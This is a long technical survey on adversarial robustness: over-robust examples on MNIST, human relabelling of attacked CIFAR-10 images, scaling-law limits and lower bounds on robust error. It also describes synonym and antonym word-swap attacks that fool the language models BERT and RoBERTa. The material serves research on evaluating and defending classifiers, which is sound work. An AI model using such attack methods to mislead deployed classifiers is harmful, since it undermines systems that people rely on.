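One response is to replace L∞ with a distance that better reflects what people see. Jacobsen and colleagues show why this is needed with a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. Adding barely visible noise changes the photograph by 24.3 in L2, while removing the tennis ball changes it by only 23.2. An L2 radius large enough to include the noisy photograph therefore also includes the one without the tennis ball.

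A perfect replacement distance is infeasible because it would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier (Lemma 4 of Tramèr and colleagues). Such a distance would always put images with the same label closest together, so anyone who had it could read every digit correctly from just ten labelled examples, one of each digit.

The reverse also holds, because a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 if two images get the same label and 1 if they don't.

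The lemma, however, rules out only a distance that works at every scale for every image. An aligned distance has to order every pair of images correctly, including pairs that no attacker would link. At a small fixed radius, a distance only has to avoid label changes within that radius, and under the margin condition an ordinary norm can do that without being aligned.

### Features more robust than the label

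It may seem odd that a model can ignore changes that people find obvious and still do well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small model of how a dataset comes about. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

Each input also has many weak features, similar to those in Tsipras and colleagues' example. People label an input by the sign of x₁ and ignore the rest.

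The larger the constant k, the less informative x₂ is. In the real world k is large, and with k = 100, x₂ has the same sign as the label only 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble a dataset tend to leave out odd and messy cases, and the model represents this by reducing k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.01, x₂ has the same sign as the label 99.5% of the time.

The rule that answers with the sign of x₂ has 99.5% accuracy on the dataset, with or without an L∞ attack of radius 0.99, because x₂ is always +1 or −1 and the attacker cannot change its sign. People's label follows the sign of x₁, which an attack of any radius above 0.5 can reverse. The attacker can therefore change people's label on every input that the rule gets right, and the rule keeps an answer that people would now call wrong.

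| Rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.99 | Agreement with people under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% |

The test set cannot reveal the problem, because it went through the same filtering as the training set. The rule based on x₂ uses a real pattern in the dataset, and the pattern holds on new examples from the same source. A benchmark that reports standard and robust accuracy would rank that rule far above the one people use.

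The Bayes classifier gives the same label as people here. Once x₁ is known, x₂ gives no further information about the label, so the Bayes label is the sign of x₁. Requiring robustness at too large a radius favours using x₂ instead.

Thresholding may play the same role in MNIST as x₂. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit, much like the rounding step that Schmidt and colleagues found helpful. Rounding cancels most L∞ changes smaller than 0.5, but it also erases faint strokes, so two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical.

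### Training on more varied digits

If the fault lies in datasets that are too tidy, more varied training data should reduce it. Tramèr and colleagues found that data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images, helped only partly. This is possibly because moving or rotating a black-and-white digit gives another black-and-white digit, so a network can still ignore faint strokes.

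Before training directly on digits that the automated attack had altered, Rauter and colleagues had ten people relabel 500 of the images and found that the algorithm's own labels were unreliable. Retraining an ordinary network on images with the algorithm's labels reduced its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, while retraining with the human labels reduced it only to 95.0%.

Even with human labels, the order of training mattered. Starting from an adversarially trained network and then adding the relabelled digits raised agreement with people from 57.9% to 67.0%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 88.9% to 52.1%. Training on both kinds of altered image at once gave 71.0% agreement and 79.0% accuracy under PGD. That is a reasonable compromise, although the ordinary network still agreed with people more often and the adversarially trained one still resisted PGD better. Results also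 varied widely between training steps. The combined network reached 76% agreement and 87% accuracy at one step, but choosing that step after seeing the scores overstates how well the network would do on new images.

### Is the radius simply too large?

One objection is that robustness at a radius of 0.4 is too much to ask, because 0.4 is close to 0.5. At 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, and no model could do better than guess.

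This is a fair criticism of the radius, but making it means accepting the main point. Researchers reported rising certified accuracy at 0.4 as progress, and people had to look at the images to discover that the radius had become too large, because the scores did not show it.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at several radii below 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the altered digits tended to fall as the training radius grew. On images altered by 0.3 or more, a network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended one did. Ordinary robustness usually drops quickly beyond the training radius, but the excessive stability carried over to larger changes.

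Choosing a better radius is hard because, as Jacobsen and colleagues found, some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A radius small enough for the closest pair is a weak test of a model's robustness on the other pairs.

### Images that the dataset never contains

The ordinary robust error already counts a model's mistakes on digits covered in optimised noise, which don't occur in MNIST, and a certificate covers every image within the radius, natural or not. It would therefore be inconsistent to object that a 3 with faint grey strokes isn't a natural digit, so misreading it shouldn't count as an error for a model trained on MNIST. Unnatural images would then count only when they improve the model's score.

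That reply doesn't establish that people are right about the grey strokes. The data provide almost no evidence about such images, and the nearest-data convention would often give the same label as the certified network. The right standard depends on how the system is used. Human judgement is the natural standard if the system reads digits on behalf of people, who would act on the 8 they see. But if the digits come from a scanner that outputs only black and white, faint strokes can only be interference, and a model is right to ignore them.

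### Is MNIST a special case?

Jacobsen and colleagues agree that MNIST is usually a poor dataset for studying adversarial examples, since its pixels are nearly binary and its classes are mostly well separated. They chose it because it was the only dataset on which many researchers considered robustness close to solved. Robustness within a fixed norm should therefore have been more likely to match human judgement on MNIST than on any other dataset.

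The objection is stronger against applying the numbers to other datasets. The usual radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about 0.03, a tenth of the smaller radius used for digits. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat changes of that size as too faint to affect what people see. They say the difficulty arises at 16/255, where some altered images look unchanged and others begin to resemble another class. In one of their examples, a frog starts to look like a deer, but standard adversarial training still requires the label "frog". When the training radius was raised from 8/255 to 16/255, the standard accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, and they attribute the drop to this conflict between label and appearance.

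To address this, they treat the two kinds of altered image differently during training. Asking people about every image would cost too much, so for changes likely to alter the label, they use the network's own predictions at a larger radius in place of human judgement. The network therefore learns partly from its own predictions, including any errors in them.

The direct evidence from people remains small, a few hundred altered digits and a few dozen labellers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a July 2026 paper on large changes that leave a model's answer the same, reports that

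 nobody had yet applied the established methods for measuring human perception to that setting. Those methods come from studies that, as *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) summarises them, compare people with models on distorted images and generally find that the two diverge in systematic ways.

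## Human labels on altered photographs and text

Benchmarks for photographs also keep the original label after an attack, but they use a much smaller radius than the digit studies, usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The first evidence from people was at larger radii.

### Fooling people and networks together

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small distance guarantees that two pictures look alike. Separate groups of people labelled original CIFAR-10 photographs and two altered versions of them. Both versions were the same distance from the original, and both attacks aimed to fool an adversarially trained network published by Mądry and colleagues. One attack also kept the structural similarity to the original high, and the other made it low. (Structural similarity is a score that roughly follows how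 alike two images look to people.)

There were two such studies, each with 100 photographs and 99 participants. The table shows how often people gave the original label:

| Attack | Unaltered | Altered, high similarity | Altered, low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, radius 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, radius 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At the same L∞ distance, then, people were right 79% or 36% of the time depending on which pixels moved in which direction.

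A wrong answer is weaker evidence than a new label, though. On the low-similarity pictures, average confidence fell from above 4 to about 3 on a five-point scale, so many of them had probably become hard to read without clearly becoming pictures of something else. Tramèr and colleagues would not count such pictures as invariance-based adversarial examples. The attacks weren't designed to produce those, since they were also meant to change the network's answer.

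Both radii are large by current standards. An L∞ radius of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and an L2 radius of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 that benchmarks commonly use for CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit on what people fail to notice, so they chose 6 by trial. They acknowledge that people may be impossible to fool at lower thresholds.

### Scaling laws that level off

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied perturbations at the benchmark radius. They investigated why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 71% when ordinary classifiers labeled nearly all unaltered images correctly.

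One possible answer was a lack of scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the test loss under attack:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E stays constant. The fitted exponents are 0.24 for N and 0.23 for D, so halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

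E depends on how realistic the synthetic images are. For a hypothetical generator whose images are statistically perfect, the fit gives E = 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert losses to accuracies with a fitted straight line,

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

which turns 0.48 into 89.8%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

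The formula was useful for networks of practical size because it implied that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder by about one percentage point, using the same amount of computation for training and less than a third of the size. The study's largest network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% standard accuracy.

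The limit near 90% is much less certain than these results, because it lies far outside the range of the experiments. A second formula, which also fitted the training runs well, gives E = 0.52, and the same line converts that to 86.8%. With the most realistic generator that Bartoldson and colleagues actually had, the first formula levels off at about 84%. E also describes one family of networks and one training method, so a better method might have a lower one. The levelling-off therefore can't show on its own that the labels are at fault. (Zhang and Sun's computed ceiling of 67.49% for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from estimated Bayes errors instead.)

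### The 2,629 images that fooled the network

To look for a cause, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, marking each answer as low or high confidence, and then labelled the originals. The language model GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked images, which would make its accuracy on the whole set 85.31% under the same assumption. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this doesn't make GPT-4 more robust than their network, because the attack did not target GPT-4.

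An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the network's failures and 7.3% of the test set, somewhat less than the 10% that an accuracy of 90% suggests.

On 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same answer. The network is correct on these images if people are the reference, but the benchmark counts them all as failures. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Training may have the same problem, because a weaker attack of the kind used in training turned one test photograph of a horse into something between a horse and a dog.

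A sample chosen in this way is well suited to estimating how many of this network's failures might not be mistakes because the label changed. About a quarter fall into this group. At least one person or model, and usually more than one, could still read each of the other 1,902 images, so most of the failures are real mistakes.

The human labels are less suited to estimating human accuracy on the whole attacked test set, because nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. If people misread 2% of those, the estimate would fall from 90.5% to 89.0%. The attack also didn't cause every human error. Accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on the originals, which means that people misread some of the originals too. Between 3 and 4 of the 9.5 points of human error would probably have occurred without any attack.

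The 90.46% isn't human robust accuracy either, because the attack searched for changes that fool a network. An attack that could search for changes that fool people would presumably lower the figure. The sample also can't contain any over-robust examples, because the network's prediction differed from the original label on every image.

The study also had only three labellers, and they knew its purpose. The direction of the result seems safe to me, since each labeller did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions, but I would treat "about a tenth" as a rough figure. The match with the scaling-law limit adds little support for that figure, because the limit moves by several points with the choice of formula, and an attack on a future, much more robust network would produce different images.

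Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. But the labellers screened only images that the network had misclassified, so dropping some of them could only raise its score. For a fair comparison, people would also need to check the images it classified correctly, and repeat the work for each new network.

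### The record since 2024

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked this network's 2024 score first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. For comparison, the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%.

MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the same network, ranks second. Its robust accuracy is 73.10% under an attack adapted to the filtering step. AutoAttack alone gives 75.28%, which would be a new record. RobustBench collects adapted attacks because developers may tune their defences, knowingly or not, to withstand AutoAttack in particular. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses the AutoAttack figure and so names MeanSparse the most robust model.

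The leaderboard's lack of movement may be due more to few new submissions than to a limit on what is possible. Bunzel counted 98 robust models in this category in July 2026, and none was newer than 2024. Researchers still use the leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the field's reference benchmark.

Even if all 727 invalid images were not counted as errors, the leading network would still be much less accurate than people. It also loses accuracy on unaltered photographs. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust networks in the category are on average 5.85 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% right. Training on pictures whose labels have changed could explain part of that gap, but so could differences in architecture, and nobody has measured how much is due to the changed labels.

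### Robust networks lead attackers to what people see

Szegedy and colleagues assumed in 2013 that small changes to an image do not change its class, and they were largely right for the networks of that time. The assumption becomes less reliable as networks improve.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network and showed the resulting images to people. The 119 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. The attacks changed photographs of 224 by 224 pixels by an L2 distance of up to 30, while two such photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise with an L2 norm of 30 hardly affects what people see.

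Changes computed from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When the changes came from a network adversarially trained at radius 3, about 90% of answers at radius 30 no longer matched the original animal. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

These changes could also steer people towards a particular animal. People picked the attack's target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same radius, had no effect. Many of the altered pictures must therefore have looked like another animal, not just a spoiled photograph.

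A benchmark can become less valid as models become more robust. An ordinary network responds to patterns that people don't notice, so an attack can change those patterns without visibly changing the picture. A robust network ignores most of them, so an attacker has to change features that people also use, and the original label may then be wrong.

People were still harder to fool than the network. The attack needed about twice the perturbation size to disrupt their answers as often as those of a second network trained the same way. Between those two sizes, a robust network gets some pictures wrong that people get right, which is consistent with the 1,902 readable failures on CIFAR-10.

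The radius of 30 is ten times the one used in training, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to standard benchmarks. A change of that size, spread evenly over all the pixel values, shifts each by about 20 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, compared with at most 8 at the CIFAR-10 benchmark radius.

### Separate training targets for the two kinds of change

Addepalli and colleagues aim to train a model that keeps its answer when people give an altered picture the same label as before, and matches people's new label when the alteration changes it. They set no requirement for pictures without a clear label. Their training method uses the network's own predictions in place of human labels.

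For a maximum radius of 16/255, the method uses ordinary adversarial training up to 12/255, and after that alternates between two kinds of step:

- For changes likely to alter the label, it runs an attack at a radius at least as large as the maximum and then scales the result back to the current radius. The target for the scaled-back picture is a weighted average of the network's predictions on the original and on the more heavily altered picture.
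- For changes likely to preserve the label, the attack has to fool the network while keeping a learned measure of visual difference small. The target is the network's prediction on the original.

The running example shows why an average is a sensible target. Suppose the attacker moves an input from 0.3 to −0.2, and the larger attack would move it on to −0.7. The probability of +1 is 65% at 0.3 and 20% at −0.7. Their equally weighted average is 42%, close to the true probability of 40% at −0.2. Standard adversarial training would instead train the model to predict +1 at −0.2 as confidently as possible.

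The average can be wrong if it uses the network's own predictions instead of the true probabilities. If the network already doesn't respond to a change that people would notice, its predictions before and after the change will be the same, and the training step will leave the mistake in place.

On RobustBench, Addepalli and colleagues' method scores 58.04% at 8/255, while adversarial weight perturbation, which it builds on, scores 56.17% with the same architecture and almost the same standard accuracy. This is a real gain by the usual measure, but it doesn't show whether the network changes its label when people change theirs. Testing at 16/255 is harder because gradient-based attacks on robust networks tend to change what people see, so they use gradient-free attacks at that size.

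The 727 invalid images are evidence against the assumption that people don't notice changes of up to 8/255, at least for attacks on today's most robust networks. They suggest that the special treatment should start at a smaller radius.

### Fickle and obstinate text models

Text has no obvious equivalent to a small change in a photograph's brightness. Replacing one word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the label stays the same.

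In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call a model fickle if it is vulnerable to adversarial examples and obstinate if it is vulnerable to over-robust ones. They use human judgement as the reference.

Two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were tested on pairs of sentences. One task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and another is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. The attacker may replace any number of words with synonyms to find fickle examples, but only one word with its antonym to find obstinate ones. For example, BERT correctly judged that two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems were duplicates. After "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one question, BERT still called the pair duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

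The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the first task. SAFER trains a model on sentences with random synonym swaps, and A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training.

| Model | Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
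| RoBERTa | A2T | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much less fickle and more obstinate, as adversarial training had done with digits. A2T left obstinacy almost unchanged on this task and lowered BERT's from 44.9% to 36.3% on the question task, although Chen and colleagues present the trade-off as a general effect of training against fickleness alone. When they altered sentences by adding or removing "not" instead of using antonyms, SAFER increased obstinacy on the question task but had no clear effect on this task.

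The balanced method trains on both kinds of swap. It adds a penalty

max(0, d(x, synonym version) + m − d(x, antonym version))

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two inputs. The penalty vanishes once the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version is, by at least the margin m. This tackles the mismatch between distance and meaning directly, and it reduced both faults compared with ordinary training, at almost no cost in accuracy. It gave up much of SAFER's protection against synonyms in exchange.

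In principle, a model that understood the words could resist both attacks, because they draw on different sets of sentences. It is unclear how much the balanced models learned about meaning. Their training swaps came from the same lists of synonyms and antonyms as the attacks, so they may have learned mainly to react to antonyms.

The true labels are the weakest part of this evidence. Chen and colleagues inferred them from the type of swap instead of asking people to label the altered sentences. They cite earlier human evaluations in which synonym swaps usually preserved the label, but also give an example where a swap changes the meaning, replacing "race" in "the whole race of human kind" with "competition". An antonym swap can also leave the label unchanged. "We should do something outdoors" follows from "the weather is great and we should go out and have fun", and it still follows if "great"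 becomes "bad". A model that keeps its answer there is right, but its answer counts as obstinate under this attack. Some of the 57% for ordinary BERT must be correct answers of this sort, and only human labels on the altered sentences could show how many.

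## Estimates of the best possible robustness on real datasets

The lowest robust error that any classifier could reach on photographs depends on their true distribution, which nobody knows. Every estimate therefore uses a substitute for that distribution, such as the images in a dataset, the same images with noise added, or the votes of human labellers. For CIFAR-10, the estimates range from 0% to about 33%, and the highest is for a radius of only 2/255.

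### Gaps between classes

If the classes never come close to each other, a robust classifier exists whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest L∞ distances, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

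| Dataset | Usual radius in their table | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

An attacker can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart, so the relevant radius is half the smallest gap between classes. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual radius. SVHN has the smallest value, 12/255. This excludes three of its 73,257 training images: one very noisy picture and two copies of a picture with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two other noisy pictures.

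Yang and colleagues then prove that a gap of at least 2r between the classes of a distribution is enough for a classifier with no errors at radius r. With two classes, the classifier uses the score

s(x) = (distance from x to class −1 − distance from x to class +1) / 2r

and answers +1 when the score is positive. An input of class +1 is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so its score is at least 1. The score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. By the certificate rule from the first section, no change smaller than r can flip the answer.

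The table describes samples rather than the distributions the theorem covers, and a sample can have wide gaps between classes even when its distribution has none. For example, we can add 3,071 coordinates of noise to every input in the running example, each normally distributed with variance 1, so that an input has as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. The noise carries no information about the label, so the Bayes error is still 15.9%, and no classifier can have a robust error below 30.9% at ε = 0.5. But two inputs almost always differ a lot in at least one noise coordinate. Among 10,000 examples, the closest two with different labels are about 3.9 apart under L∞, so this sample appears to allow perfect robustness up to a radius of about 1.9. More data wouldn't expose the overlap, because finding a pair less than 1 apart would take on the order of 10⁴³⁵ examples.

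The example exaggerates the problem for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than noise with the same number of pixels. The example still shows that the size of a gap in a sample isn't enough to answer the question.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference between samples and distributions. They argue that images from different classes may come close in principle, but so rarely that none did in the test sets, so they still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on these datasets. The absence of such pairs is reasonable evidence that near-duplicates with different labels are rare, but weaker evidence about overlap, because new inputs in the noisy version of the running example would also be far from every training example of the other class.

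They attribute the poor results of existing methods to training. The most robust methods they tested, including adversarial training and TRADES, did much better on training images than on test images, and adding dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the gap for some of them. But such a gap could also come from overlapping classes, which limit robust accuracy on new inputs however well a model is trained. In the noisy example, a flexible enough model could classify all 10,000 training examples correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on new inputs could not exceed 69.1%.

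Even if the best possible robustness is higher than what current classifiers achieve, a learner still has to find a classifier that achieves it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a robust classifier may not be learnable even if one exists and ordinary classifiers generalise well. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can always find a linear classifier with perfect standard accuracy, but these facts don't guarantee that the learner can find the robust classifier.

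A gap between classes also doesn't determine the correct labels inside it. The closest MNIST images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so some classifier keeps the original label of every training image under any change of size up to 0.3. But in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, people labeled some digits differently after changes of that size. The theorem's classifier would be over-robust on those digits, relative to human labels.

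### Transport bounds computed on samples

The transport theorem gives the lowest robust error for any distribution, including one over a finite set of images. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. They computed the distance from each image in one class to each image in the other, then used a standard algorithm to pair off as many images as possible across the classes, with the images in each pair at most 2ε apart. As in the earlier example with four inputs, the lowest robust error on that sample is the number of pairs divided by the total number of images.

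Pydi and Jog did the same for another pair of classes, which in CIFAR-10 are cats and dogs. These are the main results:

| Study | Data | Attack | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | L∞, below 0.5 | almost always 0% |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, up to about 0.2 (51/255) | 0% |
| Pydi and Jog | CIFAR-10 | L∞, up to at least 40/255 | 0% |
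| Pydi and Jog | CIFAR-10 | L2, 3 | 0% |
| Pydi and Jog | CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | L2, 3 | at least 25% |

The digits stay at zero for so long because images of two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other. An attacker needs a radius of about 0.5 to make such pixels match.

The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. Two images in the full training set already conflict at 27/255, but one conflicting pair among 50,000 images adds only 0.002 percentage points to the bound, which would be too small to see on a graph.

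Trained networks do much worse than these bounds. In the experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, adversarial training failed above an L2 radius of 1.5 for a network that correctly classified 97% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images from the two classes. The bound for cats and dogs is still zero at a radius of 3. The bound is exact for those particular images, so some classifier gets all of them right under attack at that radius.

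The lowest robust error achievable on a sample is, on average, too optimistic an estimate for photographs in general. For the classifier with the lowest robust error on the true distribution, the average robust error over random samples equals the true robust error. A classifier chosen to suit one sample does at least as well on that sample, so the average sample optimum is no higher than the true optimum. A clearly positive bound would therefore be evidence of a real limit, but a bound of zero is consistent with any true optimum. For the noisy version of the running example, matching 10,000 inputs would give a bound of 0% instead of the true 30.9%.

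Pydi and Jog consider a bound of zero implausible for strong attacks, so they add normally distributed noise to every image, as people sometimes do in training. They match images from one class with images from the other, then apply their result for two normal distributions to each pair. The 25% in the table comes from noise with a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes.

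For a pair of images at the average distance, the midpoint lies exactly one standard deviation of the noise from each image, as it does from the two class means in the running example. The noise therefore causes an error of 15.9% even without an attack. The reported 25% fits an average distance of about 18, which means noise with a standard deviation of about 9 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Pydi and Jog conclude that no algorithm trained with this noise can have a robust error below 25% on CIFAR-10. Their calculation supports that limit only when the test images are equally noisy, and nobody could recognise what such images show.

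### More than two classes

With ten classes, comparing pairs of images is no longer enough to find the lowest possible robust error, because an attacker may be able to move images from several classes to the same point. Suppose an attacker can do this to three images from three different classes. A classifier gives only one answer at that point, so it gets at most one of the three right, and its robust error on them is at least 2/3. A bound based only on pairs gives 1/2.

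In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) represent multi-class problems with a conflict hypergraph, in which a single edge can join any number of images that an attacker could make identical. Computing the exact optimum takes too long for large datasets, so they also use variants of the game between attacker and classifier that give a range for the optimum with less computation.

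García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, turn the calculation into a linear program. Each image starts with a weight, and all the weights add up to 1. The program divides the weight of every image among groups of images that fit inside a ball of radius ε, with at most one image per class in a group. A group uses up its weight only once, however many images it contains. The program looks for the lowest total W, and

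lowest robust error = 1 − W

In the example with three images, one group of three gives W = 1/3. If only pairs are allowed, the best solution splits each image's weight equally between its two pairs, which gives W = 1/2. Limiting the size of the groups can only lower the computed error, so the result remains a valid lower bound for the sample.

García Trillos and colleagues computed bounds for 100 images from each of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, using groups of up to two images and groups of up to three. The two bounds were nearly identical as long as they were below 30%. With four classes of 50 images, they could also compute the exact optimum, and the bound from pairs almost always matched it in that range. Larger groups hardly matter at moderate radii because very few sets of three or four images fit in one ball.

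They suggest using such bounds to choose a training radius, since a bound of 20% would already mean that the radius is too large. However, a low bound does not show that a radius is safe, because a thousand images are even sparser than the samples in the two-class studies.

### Human votes as label probabilities

The Bayes error can also be estimated without using distances between images. It is the average probability that the most likely label is wrong, so if the conditional class probabilities are known for a random sample of inputs, averaging that probability over the sample gives an estimate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022), by Ishida and colleagues, proposes this estimator for two classes. In the example on the line, the probability of error is 35% for an input at 0.3 and 12% for an input at 1. Over many inputs, the average approaches the Bayes error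 of 15.9%.

The estimator doesn't use the inputs, so the number of pixels makes no difference. With 10,000 exact probabilities, the standard error of the estimate would be at most a quarter of a percentage point, even with the 3,071 noise coordinates that made the distance measurements fail.

The probabilities are hard to get. CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and others published in 2019, provides labels from many people for the same CIFAR-10 photographs. According to Zhang and Sun, people disagreed to some extent on over a third of them. Zhang and Sun used the direct method of Ishida and colleagues and report Bayes errors of 3.1% to 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The higher figure appears to be for CIFAR-10, since they describe each dataset's irreducible robust error as at least six times its Bayes error.

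That estimate is hard to reconcile with the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which by Bunzel's figures has an error rate of 0.5%, well below the supposed minimum. With 10,000 test images, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. In 2022, Ishida and colleagues suggested that networks such as the Vision Transformer might have reached the Bayes error on benchmark datasets, or be about to. They proposed comparing a network's error with the estimated Bayes error to detect overfitting to a test set. Years of tuning on the same test images may explain some of the gap on CIFAR-10.

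A likelier reason is that the votes don't measure the uncertainty in the dataset's labels. If 30% of people call a blurred cat a dog, the share of such pictures labeled "dog" in the dataset may not be 30%. A network can learn from faint cues that those people missed. Careless answers also count as uncertainty, so if one person in 50 clicks the wrong button, a clear picture counts as 2% uncertain. Using few voters can instead make the uncertainty look too low. When three people label an input whose two labels are equally likely, the minority's share averages 25% instead of 50%, because it is zero in the quarter of cases where all three agree and one third in the rest.

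Even if we knew the Bayes error exactly, we would not know how much error requiring robustness adds. In Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating stripes, the Bayes error is zero, but no classifier has a robust error below 50%. Robustness depends on where the uncertain inputs lie and how close the other class is, and averaging the votes discards that information.

### Smoothing the distribution

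Zhang and Sun try to add the effect of the radius. They replace the true distribution D with a smoothed version, D′, by moving every input randomly within its perturbation ball while keeping its label. On the line with ε = 0.5, this means adding a number drawn uniformly from between −0.5 and 0.5 to each input. They argue that training for robustness amounts to fitting D′, because such training makes every input share its label with its neighbours.

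Smoothing can't lower the Bayes error, since a blurred input is never more informative than the original. On the line, the error rises from 15.9% to 16.8%. Zhang and Sun also measured the error on two synthetic two-dimensional datasets, at an L∞ radius of 0.15. It rose from 8.5% to 9.2% on Moons, which consists of two interlocking crescents, and from 5.4% to 9.7% on Chan, whose densities change more abruptly.

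Their ceiling on robust accuracy comes from a further step, Equation 27 in their paper. They give every point its most probable label under D′ and smooth a second time. Let K be the region where labels from different classes then mix, which on the line is everything within ε of the cut. With q for the density and the class probabilities under D′, the irreducible robust error is

ζ = ∫ inside K of q(x) dx + ∫ outside K of (1 − max over k of q(k | x)) q(x) dx

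The first term counts every input near the boundary as an error, and the second adds the ordinary Bayes errors farther away. Zhang and Sun present 1 − ζ as an upper bound on any classifier's robust accuracy in the usual sense.

For CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255, this gives a ceiling of 67.49%. The best certified accuracy they cite at that radius rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. They take this slow progress as a sign that certified training is approaching a limit set by the data.

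### Testing the ceiling on the line

The running example shows that the formula is not a valid bound. After smoothing with ε = 0.5, the density of class +1 at x is Φ(x − 0.5) − Φ(x − 1.5), and class −1 is its mirror image. The Bayes classifier for D′ still has its boundary at 0, so K runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Integrating the densities gives the first row of this table. The second row uses the same formula and the same K, but with the original distribution D.

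| Distribution in the formula | Inside K | Errors outside K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, D′ | 24.1% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Original, D | 24.2% | 6.7% | 30.9% |

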